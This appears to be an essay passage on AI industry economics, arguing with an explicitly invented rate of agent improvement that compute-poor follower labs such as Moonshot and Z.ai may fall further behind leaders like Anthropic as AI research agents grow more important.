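A follower whose AI agents are months behind the leader's could get much less research out of each chip. Suppose, using an invented rate, that agents get better at choosing experiments, so that the compute they need for a given result halves every three months. An open-weight agent six months behind the leader's would then need four times as much compute for the same result. A follower using that agent with a tenth of the leader's chips could do only a fortieth as much useful experimentation. If it rented the leader's agent instead, it could do a tenth as much. If agents improved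 more slowly, a six-month delay would put the follower at less of a disadvantage.

Good agents help a follower keep up but do not cancel the leader's large advantage in compute, because the leader uses them too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill for chips and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026 was more than 30 times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June. Much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, but what remains for research is probably still far more than Moonshot can pay for. Running the agents also takes chips, and a follower that rents them from the leader pays the leader's profit margin on every token.

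Running ten times as many experiments doesn't give the leader ten times the advantage, however, because a follower can skip many of those that failed elsewhere. Better agents also let the follower do more with the chips it has. At the invented rate above, about ten months of improvement would make up for having a tenth of the chips, so a follower could then repeat the leader's experiments from ten months earlier as quickly as the leader ran them. It would stay behind by a roughly constant number of months.

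The leaders could try to keep their best research agents to themselves, as Anthropic partly does by not offering its Mythos models to the general public. Followers could then no longer rent those agents to help with their own research, but the leaders would lose sales. Anthropic needs revenue from its best models to meet its spending commitments. Cheap rivals add to the pressure to sell them, since customers have less reason to pay Anthropic's prices if it sells only its second-best model. A lab whose investors would cover the lost revenue could hold its models back for longer.

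Followers with few chips are the most likely to fall further behind. Meta ended 2025 with nearly as many chips as Anthropic and can rent or build good agents, so faster AI research might help it catch up. Moonshot and Z.ai have fewer chips, and the new American export rule limits what they can use abroad. If AI help with research becomes as important as Lifland and colleagues expect, these companies could end up selling models much less capable than the leaders' best, even if they remain only six months behind.
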